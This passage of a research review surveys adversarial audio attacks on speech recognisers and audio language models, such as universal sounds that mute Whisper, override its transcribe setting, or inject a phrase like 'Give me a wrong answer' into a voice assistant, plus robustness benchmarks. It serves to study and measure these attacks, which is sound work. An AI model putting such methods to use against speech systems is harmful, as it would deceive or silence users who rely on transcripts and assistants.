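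They made such versions of 100 English sentences from three speakers, played them indoors through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The altered recordings had a WER of 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for the originals played and recorded in the same way. In a separate listening test, ten volunteers heard no difference between original and altered clips in 86% of pairs, and their transcripts of the altered clips had a WER of 5.5%. Liao's group calls the loudspeaker test preliminary because it involved few speakers and devices. The test also doesn't show that a faint added perturbation of the 2022 kind would survive playback.

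Targeted attacks are harder to carry out over the air. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes one tested by playing each sound ten times through a small portable speaker and recording it with a laptop's microphone. An attempt counted as a success only when the transcript matched the chosen sentence exactly. A stronger penalty on the perturbation's loudness unexpectedly made the attack more effective, but finding the perturbation then took far more steps.

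Attackers may not need the weights of the exact model they target. Recordings that Liao and colleagues altered using Whisper small produced a word error rate of 53.0% on Whisper large, and 39.8% and 42.1% on two CTC models, whose design is quite different.

The newest recognisers in these tests often pass the output of a speech encoder to a large language model. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (November 2026), Zhang, Mi and colleagues attacked the encoder. They computed perturbations that change what several public encoders, including those of Whisper and HuBERT, extract from a recording. HuBERT is a model that learns from untranscribed audio. They kept the perturbations close to the masking threshold to make them less noticeable.

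The perturbation, computed using HuBERT's gradients, gave a WER of 192.8% on HuBERT. Random noise with the same energy gave 9.8%. When the researchers shifted the perturbation in time before adding it to the recording, the WER was only 13.9%. The shifted sound had the same loudness and mixture of frequencies, so nearly all the harm came from the perturbation's precise alignment with that recording.

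Zhang and colleagues then tried the perturbations on recognisers whose weights they had not used, including the open models Qwen3-ASR, VibeVoice-ASR and Fun-ASR, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, which is available only as a service. They report that the attack transferred strongly across the recognisers they tested. An attacker with access to a recogniser's own weights could probably do more damage.

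## Single sounds that disrupt any recording, 2024–2026

Apart from one sound that misled Whisper's language detector, Olivier and Raj computed a new perturbation for every recording they attacked. From 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge looked for a single sound that would make Whisper fail on whatever speech came after it. The two kinds of attack support different claims about a model:

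- One sound per recording: for every recording x, there is a sound δ that makes the model fail on x.
- One sound for all recordings: there is a sound δ that makes the model fail on nearly every x.

The claim that one sound can disrupt almost any recording is much stronger than the claim that a disruptive perturbation can be computed for each recording. A perturbation computed for one recording can exploit quirks of that recording, such as a mumbled word that the model nearly got wrong anyway, whereas a fixed sound has to exploit something that the model does with almost all speech. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) takes the universal perturbation of 2019 as evidence of such weaknesses, shared across a recogniser's decision boundaries.

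*DUAP* (2026), a paper on attacking voice-control systems, notes that a fixed sound also avoids the computation for each recording that limits real-time attacks. But earlier universal perturbations usually had to line up precisely with the speech, as Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*. The Cambridge group avoided this by placing the sound before the speech. The speech itself is unchanged, so damage to it cannot explain the errors.

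### Making Whisper write nothing

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) searched for a sound that would make Whisper return an empty transcript. They looked for one that made the end-of-text token, which closes every transcript, as likely as possible to come first, on average across about five hours of LibriSpeech audiobook recordings.

Each sound lasted 0.64 seconds, and no sample could exceed 0.02 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. The researchers computed one sound for each of eight Whisper models, but did not test Whisper large. These are the percentages of new recordings for which the model wrote nothing:

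| Model | Audiobooks | TED talks | BBC television | Volunteers reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| tiny | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| base.en | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| base | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| small.en | 98.6 | 93.1 | 98.3 | 92.4 |
| small | 98.7 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 97.0 |
| medium.en | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| medium | 97.8 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.9 |

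A random sound of the same length had no effect. Without an attack, the audiobook transcripts averaged about 18 words and none were empty.

The attack generalised out of distribution. The researchers computed the sounds using only audiobooks, but the sounds muted more than 90% of recordings from every other source tested, so Whisper's accuracy on varied speech did not protect it.

Raina and colleagues also suggest a benign use for such a sound, which is to stop an eavesdropper from transcribing private recordings automatically.

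### A sound that acts as the end-of-text token

Whisper uses the audio to determine when a transcript is finished, so some feature of the audio must be able to raise the probability of the end-of-text token. Raina and colleagues describe their sound as an acoustic realisation of that token, in effect a way of pronouncing it. Whisper has a separate check for recordings without speech. The sound never triggered it, so the model had not simply classified the recording as silence.

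To see what drove the decision, they measured how strongly the first token depended on small changes to each part of the audio. When the attack on Whisper medium succeeded, the token was about 24 times as sensitive to the added sound as to the speech. When the attack failed, the token was about 2.6 times as sensitive to the speech as to the added sound.

The recordings that the sound failed to mute completely were mostly long utterances. Without the sound, Whisper medium's transcripts of these recordings averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the others. The sound still cut the 43-word average to 25, almost entirely by making Whisper leave words out. More speech may give the decoder more evidence that there is something to transcribe. The test recordings were also short, at about six seconds on average. In a long file, a single sound at the start would be present only in the first of Whisper's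 30-second windows.

Muting carried over less reliably from transcription to translation into English:

| Model | French (%) | German (%) | Russian (%) | Korean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 99.9 | 94.6 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| base | 73.1 | 70.0 | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| small | 53.4 | 59.1 | 39.2 | 65.7 |
| medium | 10.5 | 50.7 | 21.7 | 15.5 |

Raina and colleagues observed that the attack tended to weaken as the source language became less like English. The pattern is weak, since Korean was the easiest language to mute on the small model and French was the hardest on the medium model. The experiment also changed the task and the spoken language together, so it cannot show which change weakened the attack.

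No sound muted a Whisper model that the researchers had left out of the search. Sounds computed on the tiny or medium model muted the other sizes 0% of the time. When the researchers searched on two to four English-only models at once, the best sounds muted only two of them.

They attribute this to the end-of-text token having no real sound. Every model must learn roughly the same sound for "zoo", but each can represent the end of a transcript in its own way. To test this, they compared the token's position relative to ordinary words across models' vocabularies. For most pairs of models, its position varied more than an ordinary word's, as they expected. But the measure predicts transfer poorly. Between tiny and small, the token's position was about as stable as an ordinary word's, yet the sound for tiny never muted small. Between tiny.en and base.en, the position differed greatly, but one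 of the joint sounds muted both.

### Overriding the transcribe setting

A control token sets Whisper to transcribe or translate, and someone who can only submit audio cannot change it. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) looked for a sound that would make Whisper medium translate non-English speech into English when the operator had set it to transcribe.

They computed the sounds on French recordings and tested them at three strengths on new recordings. A language detector estimated how likely each output was to be English, and BLEU measured translation quality by overlap with a reference translation.

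| Condition | Largest amplitude | Length (seconds) | Output in English (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to transcribe, no attack | | | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Set to transcribe, weak attack | 0.02 | 0.64 | 42.9 | 8.6 |
| Set to transcribe, medium attack | 0.2 | 0.64 | 62.4 | 11.0 |
| Set to transcribe, strong attack | 2.0 | 5.12 | 98.2 | 17.5 |
| Set to translate, no attack | | | 100 | 17.4 |

The strong attack should not count as a faint perturbation, because its amplitude of 2.0 is beyond the normal range of digital audio and it lasts more than five seconds. Ordinary equipment would clip the sound unless it were turned down, and Raina and Gales did not test whether it would still work in either case. The weak attack had the same limits as the muting sounds but switched fewer than half of the recordings to translation. Muting was probably easier because the model has to output only one token,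 whereas translation requires a whole sentence in another language.

Each recording either switched completely or not at all. A stronger sound switched more recordings but did not produce transcripts that mixed French and English. The decoder's design probably contributes, since a sentence that has begun in English is likely to continue in English.

For German, Russian and Korean speech, the strong attack produced English at least 95% of the time, but the translations were worse than those from Whisper's own translation mode. BLEU was 18.9 in translation mode and 13.0 under attack for German, and 14.6 and 10.4 for Russian. Part of the drop came from invented words. Under attack, 167 translations from Russian began with "however, it is clear that", compared with only one without the attack. Whisper was apparently transcribing the added sound as speech.

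### Control tokens as a point of attack

Both attacks exploit the special tokens that let Whisper perform several tasks. The muting sound makes the decoder produce the end-of-text token too early. The other sound makes the model behave as if it had received the translate token, even though the operator supplied the transcribe token and the sound does not change it. Setting the task explicitly therefore does not protect a service from this attack, although setting the language does protect it from a misled language detector.

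This happens because the decoder uses both the control tokens and the encoded audio to choose each word, and nothing in the design guarantees that it will follow the control tokens when the two conflict. A model that performs more tasks gives an attacker more behaviours to target.

Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in speech language models, which take written instructions in place of a few fixed task tokens. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper large-v3's encoder to a language model, and IBM's Granite-Speech. A 0.64-second sound muted Qwen2-Audio on none of the test recordings, a 1.6-second sound on 95.5%, and a 3.2-second sound on all of them. The 3.2-second sound muted Granite-Speech on 98.5% of recordings when the model took the most likely token at each step, but on 46.0% when it compared several candidate transcripts. The group also designed sounds meant to mute only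 speakers of one gender or language, and reported that these could be highly effective.

A CTC model has no decoder that can stop early, so a sound before the speech should have less control over what follows. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues' sounds replaced the whole transcript only on the eight models that write text token by token, with success rates of 84% to 99.6%. The sounds could insert a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript on all 13 models, including five CTC models, with an average success rate of 97.6%. When a phrase was inserted, 10–21% of the remaining words differed from the normal output on Whisper, compared with 1–4% on the CTC models.

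### Partial suppression and fainter sounds

The muting sounds are quiet but may still be audible. They resemble a short burst of static, and the speech can mask them only slightly because they come before it. Raina and colleagues judged audibility from amplitude and spectrograms rather than by asking listeners.

In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) tried to make the sounds fainter and shorter. They used two small models, tiny.en and small.en, and tested each sound on 250 excerpts from TED talks. With the original aim of complete suppression, they could reduce the largest amplitude from 0.02 to 0.005, a cut of 12 dB, and still mute tiny.en on every recording and small.en on 97.9%. At 0.0025, the rates fell to 74.2% and 9.4%.

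They then relaxed the aim to partial suppression. Instead of demanding the end-of-text token immediately, they raised its probability across the first several positions in the transcript, so that Whisper might write a few words before stopping. These are the percentages of empty transcripts on tiny.en under each aim:

| Largest amplitude | Length (seconds) | Complete suppression (%) | Partial suppression (%) |
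|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.64 | 100 | 96.4 |
| 0.0025 | 0.64 | 74.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.00125 | 0.64 | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.4 | 80.4 | 97.9 |
| 0.005 | 0.3 | 37.6 | 87.6 |
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 21.6 | 6.2 |

Partial suppression did better with sounds of 0.3 or 0.4 seconds, but it did not clearly make fainter sounds effective. Wong and Shen argue that it did, because tiny.en's WER at an amplitude of 0.00125 rose from about 37% to 97%. The 97% figure is puzzling, since fewer than 9% of the transcripts were empty and their average length fell by only a tenth.

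On small.en, the new objective was much worse than the old one. At an amplitude of 0.005 it muted 4% of recordings, and the researchers say the search had not converged. They ran most experiments only once, so some of the differences on tiny.en may also be due to chance.

The better-supported finding is that the original sounds were louder than necessary for small models, though this may not hold for large ones. When Raina and colleagues tightened the limits on length and amplitude, the attack's success rate generally fell fastest on the larger and multilingual models. They suggest that training on more data makes a universal end-of-text sound harder to find, which would be a modest benefit of scale.

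Partial suppression did not improve transfer between models. Neither kind of sound muted small.en when computed on tiny.en, or vice versa. Filtering out most of the energy above 7 kHz reduced the rate of complete muting on tiny.en from 100% to 35%, but a cutoff of 7.5 kHz had almost no effect.

### Attacking people as they speak

Wong and Shen, like the Cambridge group, added their sounds to audio files, but Liu and colleagues played theirs through a loudspeaker near a laptop that was recording speech. They made the sounds resemble a phone notification or a car horn and designed them to withstand echoes and noise. Across offices, flats and cars, the sounds inserted a chosen phrase 91.5% of the time and replaced the whole transcript 89.5% of the time. In a car moving at 40–50 miles per hour, success rates fell to between 73% and 83%.

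They also tested Whisper base with five people holding unscripted conversations, and success rates stayed high. In a demonstration with an open-source voice assistant, a sound added "Give me a wrong answer" before a question about the capital of the United States, and the assistant answered Albuquerque.

These sounds were audible but disguised as background noise. Listeners rated their naturalness between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for genuine background sounds. In the indoor tests, the loudspeaker was only 10 or 20 centimetres from the laptop. The attackers needed the recogniser's weights to compute the sounds, and they did not establish whether the sounds would work on commercial services.

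In *Hearing the Unspoken* (June 2026), Xie, Cullen and colleagues tried another way to attack live speech. A universal sound is the same whatever the person says, and tailoring a perturbation to the speech normally requires the complete recording. Their system transcribes the first few seconds and uses a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the next words. Another network uses the audio and the text to produce a three-second perturbation for the upcoming speech.

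They tested this on wav2vec 2.0 with LibriSpeech recordings at an SNR of 20 dB, which is much louder than Olivier and Raj's perturbations. In the best case, after one second of listening and with no delay, the WER rose from 2.05% to 35.63%. A universal perturbation raised it to 17.37%. The advantage shrinks once the attacker needs time to compute. These are average WERs in percent over listening times of one, two, three and four seconds:

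| Attack | No delay | 0.5-second delay | 1-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and predicted words | 27.9 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| Audio and the recogniser's transcript of the coming words | 17.9 | 16.2 | 18.1 |
| Audio only | 15.6 | 17.1 | 14.2 |
| Universal perturbation | 13.8 | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| PGD with the whole recording | 14.2 | 13.6 | 12.8 |

The system took 0.56 to 0.73 seconds to run, nearly all of it spent on the language model, so a faster language model would help. As built, the system cannot meet the no-delay condition, and the one-second column is the nearest realistic test. With a one-second delay, predicted words added less than three points to what the attacker could achieve from audio alone.

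With no delay, the attack did more damage when it used guessed words than when it used a transcript of what the person actually went on to say, so the results also don't show that the attack works because its predictions are accurate. Guessed words also beat PGD, which had the whole recording and the correct transcript, but PGD ran for only 40 steps and probably missed much stronger perturbations.

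Perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised the WER of HuBERT, another CTC model, from about 2% to as much as 19%. They barely affected Whisper small, which had an average WER of 4.4%, compared with about 4% on clean speech. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the difference between CTC and encoder-decoder models. Some attacks can still transfer between the two types, since recordings that Liao's group altered using Whisper small also misled two CTC models. Xie and colleagues did not play their perturbations through a loudspeaker, so it is unknown whether they would work in a real room.

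## Both kinds of robustness measured on the same models, 2024–2025

Most attack studies tested only a few models on clean audiobook recordings, and most studies of unfamiliar speech did not include attacks, so neither kind of study could show whether the recognisers most robust to accents, echoes and noise are also the hardest to attack. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) ran both kinds of test on more than 20 English recognisers and a few Spanish ones.

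### The 114 test conditions

The benchmark has 114 test conditions, or scenarios, in six groups:

- Clean speech: audiobooks from LibriSpeech test-clean, TED talks and Spanish audiobooks.
- Conversation: the CHiME-6 dinner parties and the AMI meetings, recorded both by microphones that the speakers wore and by microphones elsewhere in the room.
- Varied speech: accented recordings from Common Voice, and synthetic speech made from the transcripts of the clean recordings.
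- Surroundings: the clean recordings with added noise, music, other voices, echo or room acoustics.
- Digital changes: the clean recordings with white noise, filtering, or effects such as a shift in pitch or speed.
- Adversarial attacks on the clean recordings.

The accented English consists of 640 recordings, about a quarter of them South Asian and a quarter British. The team kept only those that an automatic quality estimate rated as clean, so that errors would reflect the accent and not a bad microphone. Most of the simulated conditions come in four strengths. The speed, for instance, goes up to double, and the noise goes from an SNR of 30 dB to 0 dB. (One passage of the paper gives 40 to 10 dB for everyday noise.)

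Both attacks are white-box and untargeted, with SNR limits of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. One runs PGD on each recording. The other is the universal attack that Neekhara and colleagues introduced in 2019, with its perturbation computed on separate development recordings. At 10 dB a listener would easily hear the added sound.

### Scores adjusted for sound quality

The basic score is WERD, the number of percentage points that a condition adds to a model's WER. For a simulated condition, it is the WER on the altered recordings minus the WER on the originals. Real accented or conversational recordings have no clean originals, so Shah and colleagues instead subtract the model's WER on LibriSpeech, or on Spanish audiobooks for Spanish speech.

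A plain average of these scores would depend mostly on the hardest conditions. For the non-adversarial conditions, the team therefore divides WERD by an estimate of how much the sound quality has suffered:

NWERD = 100 × WERD / D

NWERD (normalised WERD) is WERD divided by D and multiplied by 100, so errors count for more on recordings that still sound good. (The paper does not mention the factor of 100, but its reported scores include it.) D comes from PESQ and DNSMOS, two programs that predict how people would rate a recording's quality, and the team rescaled it to have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. Accented English has a D of 33.1 and added 3.7 points to Whisper large-v2's WER, for an NWERD of 11.2. Dinner parties recorded from across the room have a D of 102.2, so a WERD of 48.6 becomes an NWERD of 47.6.

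Shah and colleagues do not normalise the attack scores. An attack produces different sounds for each model, with different quality ratings, so normalising could make a model look more robust just because the perturbations computed against it sounded worse.

### Opposite winners

These are the nine English models in the main results, which leave out small and less accurate ones:

| Model | Type | Non-adversarial conditions, average NWERD | Universal attack, WERD | Attack on each recording, WERD |
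|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | encoder-decoder | 13.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet transducer, 1.1 billion parameters | transducer | 15.0 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
| Whisper medium | encoder-decoder | 15.4 | 3.7 | 56.6 |
| Parakeet CTC, 1.1 billion parameters | CTC | 15.9 | 8.4 | 71.2 |
| Canary | encoder-decoder | 17.5 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | CTC | 33.5 | 7.0 | 41.0 |
| HuBERT XL | CTC | 33.5 | 13.9 | 36.8 |
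| Whisper base | encoder-decoder | 33.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | CTC | 42.4 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

(Parakeet and Canary are NVIDIA models. The self-trained wav2vec 2.0 also learned from transcripts that a recogniser had produced.)

Whisper large-v2 did best in the non-adversarial conditions, but an attack on each recording added 53.6 points to its word error rate. Wav2vec 2.0 large did worst in the non-adversarial conditions and best under this attack. Shah and colleagues concluded that the models most robust to non-adversarial disturbances are mediocre against adversarial ones.

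Accuracy on ordinary test sets did not reliably predict robustness. Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time, and Whisper large-v2 was tenth, yet Canary came fifth in the benchmark's non-adversarial conditions. It was much more sensitive than the larger Whisper models to echo, real room acoustics and changes in speed and pitch.

Across all nine models, the reversal is weaker than it is between the two extremes. The rank correlation between the non-adversarial scores and the scores for attacks on each recording is about −0.27, on a scale from +1 (identical orderings) to −1 (exactly reversed orderings). With nine models, it would have to be beyond about ±0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

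Leaving out a single model can also change the correlation greatly, to about −0.63 without Whisper base or about +0.04 without wav2vec 2.0 large. Nor are the nine models independent, since three are Whisper models, three come from NVIDIA, and the other three learned from untranscribed audio before they were trained to transcribe. The data are too few to show that increasing resistance to ordinary disturbances reduces resistance to attacks, but they do show that a model can do very well on one and badly on the other.

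The universal attack did not reverse the models' ranking. Wav2vec 2.0 large did worst under it, and the rank correlation between scores under this attack and the non-adversarial scores is about +0.28. For the six Spanish models, the correlation between the non-adversarial scores and scores under the per-recording attack is about +0.26. A small Spanish wav2vec 2.0 had the lowest WERD under the per-recording attack, at 33.8, but it already got 25.7% of the words wrong on clean speech.

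### Audiobooks and TED talks

The attack scores in the main results are averages over audiobooks and TED talks, and the two datasets give very different pictures. These are unnormalised WERDs, in percentage points, for the seven models with separate attack scores:

| Model | Audiobooks, non-adversarial | Audiobooks, attack on each recording | TED talks, non-adversarial | TED talks, attack on each recording |
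|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.5 | 43.6 | 4.0 | 63.6 |
| Whisper medium | 6.0 | 51.9 | 6.1 | 61.3 |
| Canary | 7.4 | 61.7 | 7.5 | not reported |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 12.6 | 58.0 | 17.0 | 24.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 13.2 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 18.9 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 17.9 |
| Whisper base | 19.8 | 96.7 | 19.0 | 80.3 |

(The non-adversarial columns cover only the simulated conditions and synthetic speech. The paper labels these figures as normalised, but they match the main results only if they are plain WERDs.)

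On audiobooks, Whisper large-v2 did best on both tests. Its WER under attack was 47.5%, almost the same as wav2vec 2.0 large's 47.3%. The rank correlation across these seven models is +0.5, so models that did better in the non-adversarial conditions also tended to do better under attack. The reversal between Whisper large-v2 and wav2vec 2.0 large comes entirely from the TED talks, where the attack added 63.6 points to Whisper's WER and only 17.9 to wav2vec 2.0's.

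Missing results also affect the averages. Canary's 61.7 comes from audiobooks alone, where the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 had a similar score of 58.0. The wav2vec 2.0 model's average is lower, at 41.0, because it also includes TED talks, where the model did much better. The paper has no separate attack scores for the Parakeet models, so their averages may also leave out TED talks.

Shah and colleagues point out the difference between the datasets but do not explain it. A likely explanation is that the search for perturbations worked poorly on the TED talks. These wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech and make several times as many errors on the talks even without an attack, so it would be odd if they were really much harder to attack there. White noise added 24.7 points to wav2vec 2.0 large's WER on the talks, more than the attack did. The noise was 10 dB louder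 on average, but a computed perturbation usually does far more harm than random noise even at a much lower level.

### Model size, training data and model type

The team also looked for features that robust models have in common, using the smaller models as well.

Size was the clearest factor. Larger models tended to have lower WERDs in both kinds of test, although the larger HuBERT was no more robust than the smaller one. The multilingual Whisper models provide a fairly well-controlled comparison because they were trained on the same web audio. On audiobooks under adversarial attack, their WERDs were 96.7 for base, 71.1 for small, 51.9 for medium and 43.6 for large-v2. Olivier and Raj had found the same pattern in 2022. On TED talks, however, large-v2 did slightly worse than medium.

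The number of hours of training data had only a minor influence on either kind of robustness, but this comparison treats all audio alike. HuBERT XL, trained on 60,000 hours of almost entirely untranscribed audio, had an average NWERD of 33.5, while Parakeet, trained on 64,000 hours with transcripts, averaged about 15. The result is therefore weak evidence about how more transcribed or more varied speech would affect robustness.

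More accurate models on clean speech also tended to be more robust, but the relationship was much weaker for attacks.

Shah and colleagues also concluded that CTC models resist attacks better than encoder-decoder models, but Parakeet CTC is a clear counterexample. Its WERD of 71.2 is the second worst of the nine. The Parakeet transducer, which has the same number of parameters and amount of training data, has a WERD of 69.1, so the choice between CTC and a transducer made almost no difference, at least for this pair.

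The CTC models that did well were the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models, which were also all pretrained on untranscribed audio and take raw samples as input instead of a spectrogram. DeepSpeech, a CTC model without this pretraining, had a WERD of 62.9 under attack on audiobooks, worse than Whisper medium and large-v2. The encoder-decoder group also included the smallest Whisper models, whose very high scores made the group look worse. The benchmark therefore cannot separate the effect of CTC from these other differences.

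Olivier and Raj found the opposite in an earlier experiment that isolated model type better, reported in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. They attacked two encoder-decoders trained on LibriSpeech, and also attacked each model's encoder alone, using a CTC output layer. The full encoder-decoders had lower WERs under PGD, and targeted attacks on them needed louder perturbations. Olivier and Raj suspected that the extra layers might make the gradients less useful to the attacker, which would make the models look more robust than they are.

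Shah and colleagues also suggest that discrete representations, which are speech features rounded to a fixed set of codes, may help. Rounding might be expected to absorb small changes to the audio. But Zhang and colleagues attacked S3Tokenizer, a program that converts speech into such codes, with perturbations computed partly from its own gradients. The attack made 99.9% of the codes wrong, compared with 56.1% under random noise of the same energy, so rounding evidently gave no protection against it.

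### When a low score means a weak attack

The figures of 53.6 for Whisper large-v2 and 31.1 for wav2vec 2.0 large are only lower bounds on the harm an attacker can do at those sound levels, because a better search might do more damage. The gap between them is therefore weak evidence of which model is harder to attack.

There is good evidence that wav2vec 2.0's minimum is far too low. In the same earlier experiment, Olivier and Raj ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack for 5,000 steps on a wav2vec 2.0 large model trained to transcribe on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. The attack produced the attacker's exact sentence for all 100 recordings, at a mean SNR of 32 dB. Such a transcript has nearly every original word wrong. If the benchmark's attack had done the same at 30, 20 and 10 dB, and had no effect at 40 dB, the model's WERD on audiobooks would have been roughly 73 instead of 44.3.

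The smaller wav2vec 2.0 base had a WERD of only 19.9 under attack on TED talks. Olivier and Raj had raised the WER of the same kind of model to 96% on audiobooks at 20 dB, without using its final weights. They used the public version from before it was trained to transcribe, and looked for a perturbation that changed its internal representation of the recording as much as possible. If the model failed as badly on TED talks at just the two loudest attack levels, its WERD would be about 39.

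Some of wav2vec 2.0's advantage may still be real. In that experiment, the targeted attack succeeded on the two Transformer models at mean SNRs of 37 and 40 dB, but it needed a perturbation 5 to 8 dB louder to succeed on wav2vec 2.0 large.

The benchmark's universal attack has the opposite bias and makes Whisper look too robust. On audiobooks, the universal sound added only 1.7 points to Whisper medium's WER and 3.6 to Whisper base's. But the muting sounds of Raina and colleagues made both models write nothing for nearly all audiobook recordings, and an empty transcript has a WER of 100%. The comparison is not exact because the two attacks have different limits on loudness. The universal attack uses a method designed for DeepSpeech, a CTC model, which probably missed the weakness in Whisper's decoder. Shah and colleagues instead interpret the small increases in WER as a sign that small Whisper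 models stop a perturbation from working across recordings.

The same attack may not be equally strong on every model, partly because the benchmark attacks each model using the loss it was trained with. For a CTC model, this loss depends on all the ways of aligning the correct text with the audio. For an encoder-decoder, it measures the error on each token when the decoder is given the correct earlier tokens. In actual use, the decoder must continue from its own mistakes, which this loss does not account for. Raising one loss may therefore damage the transcript more than raising the other, even at the same SNR.

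Changing the attack can also change the ranking of models. Olivier and Raj found that Transformers were harder to attack than LSTMs, an older type of network, with PGD but easier with Carlini and Wagner's method. The latter was least effective against the LSTM encoder-decoder, where it succeeded 66% of the time at a mean SNR of only 14 dB.

A model can look robust because its gradients are tiny or misleading, a problem known as gradient obfuscation. PGD then stops making progress, although harmful perturbations still exist. To check for this, a tester can run PGD for longer, start it from several points, try another loss, or use perturbations computed on a similar model. If any of these does more damage than the original attack, the original robustness score was too high.

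An adaptive attack goes further because the tester designs it around how the particular model or defence works. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) uses adaptive attacks on tasks such as recognising commands and emotions. It combines AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two adaptive attacks on its own defence and a fourth attack that takes account of human hearing. One adaptive attack targets the classifier's margin between the correct answer and the alternatives, and the other is designed to move the model's combined internal representation as far as possible. Speech Robust Bench has no equivalent tests for its recognisers.

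### Comparing percentages

The two main averages are on different scales. Whisper large-v2's 53.6 under attack is in percentage points, but its 13.0 in the non-adversarial conditions is not, because each WERD was divided by a quality estimate. About two-thirds of the 13.0 also comes from two of the nine categories, the near and distant recordings of conversations. The figures for audiobooks allow a fairer comparison. Simulated disturbances and synthetic speech added 3.5 points on average, while the attack added 43.6.

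WERD also favours models that were inaccurate before the attack. DeepSpeech got 38.0% of the words wrong on clean TED talks, so it had less room to get worse. The attack added 51.5 points to its WER and 63.6 points to Whisper large-v2's, which makes DeepSpeech look more robust. But DeepSpeech's WER under attack was still higher, at 89.5% compared with 75.7% for Whisper.

Inserted words can push WER far above 100%. Attacks on Spanish audiobooks added 269.9 points to Whisper tiny's WER. Once a transcript is useless, further insertions hardly matter to the user, but a few very long outputs can dominate an average. Reporting the share of transcripts that an attack makes useless, alongside the average WER, would help.

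Averaging over four sound levels also hides how a model's errors vary with the loudness of the perturbation. A model that withstands faint perturbations but fails completely at 10 dB can have the same average as one that gets a moderate number of words wrong at every level. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would much prefer to attack the second model. Olivier and Raj put the threshold for an imperceptible perturbation at roughly 30 to 40 dB, so half of the benchmark's levels are louder than that.

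### Tests of newer recognisers

Most of the recognisers in Speech Robust Bench date from before 2024, and none uses a large language model to write the transcript. Later benchmarks cover newer systems but tend to focus on one kind of robustness. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) evaluates 40 recognisers on accents, emotional speech, conversation and realistic noise, all non-adversarial conditions. *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests four types of attack in conversations with audio language models, which answer spoken questions as well as transcribe speech.

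"Adversarial" can also have a different meaning in these tests. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) measures audio language models under white noise, silenced stretches and "adversarial audio injection", in which a synthetic voice speaks a wrong answer during the recording. This tests whether a model can resist a misleading suggestion, but it doesn't involve a perturbation computed against the model's weights.

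Among recent studies, the one by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing both kinds of robustness on the same models. They connected the speech front ends used in newer systems to a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, and had it identify the intent of spoken commands. Adversarial perturbations lowered the scores more than random noise did, even when the noise was louder, at an SNR of 5 dB. They also attacked complete recognisers and four audio language models, including Gemini 3 Flash. The study covers newer systems than Speech Robust Bench, but it compares attacks with random noise, not with accents, conversational speech or room acoustics.

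The non-adversarial results in such a comparison are also harder to trust for newer recognisers. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open recognisers, seven of them built on language models, on recordings where the official transcript is wrong or part of the sound is missing. In one example, the speaker says "Thank you Mr. President" but the official transcript has only "Mr. President". The highest-scoring models often reproduced the incorrect transcript, and could output numbers that the researchers had silenced in the audio.

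Several models still behaved this way when the researchers added noise or echo to the recordings. Most of Speech Robust Bench's conditions are altered copies of well-known test sets, so a new model could score well partly because it has adapted to them. Lebryk and colleagues therefore also collected European Parliament speeches from June 2026, after all the models' training had ended, and new audiobook recordings by readers who had only recently become active.

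## What in the training data produces generalisation, 2025–2026

OpenAI kept Whisper's training data private, so outsiders could not alter it and see how the model changed. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (August 2025) avoided this problem in *OLMoASR* by keeping Whisper's architecture, tokenizer and test procedure and collecting new data. They gathered 3 million hours of English audio and 17 million transcripts from the public internet, and filtered this to 1 million hours. They trained models in all of Whisper's sizes, mostly on 440,000 of those hours, and released the models, the code and a list of the recordings.

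The copies performed nearly as well as the originals on average. Across 14 sets of short recordings, the medium OLMoASR model has an average WER of 12.8%, and Whisper medium.en has 12.4%. In each of the two smallest pairs, the models are within half a point of each other. But Whisper does better at every size on CHiME-6, a set of conversations recorded in people's homes, by between 1.6 and 5.1 points. OpenAI's data or training probably included something useful for that kind of speech that the copy lacks.

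OLMoASR also reproduces Whisper's effective robustness. Its 74-million-parameter model has a WER of 3.7% on LibriSpeech test-clean, close to the 3.3% of a similarly sized wav2vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech. Across Common Voice, CHiME-6, CORAAL and the two versions of the AMI meetings, the OLMoASR model averages 29.2% and the wav2vec 2.0 model averages 51.4%. LibriSpeech is still an uneven basis for comparison, because only the wav2vec 2.0 model was trained on it, but researchers can now inspect the data behind OLMoASR's result.

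### Removing bad transcripts

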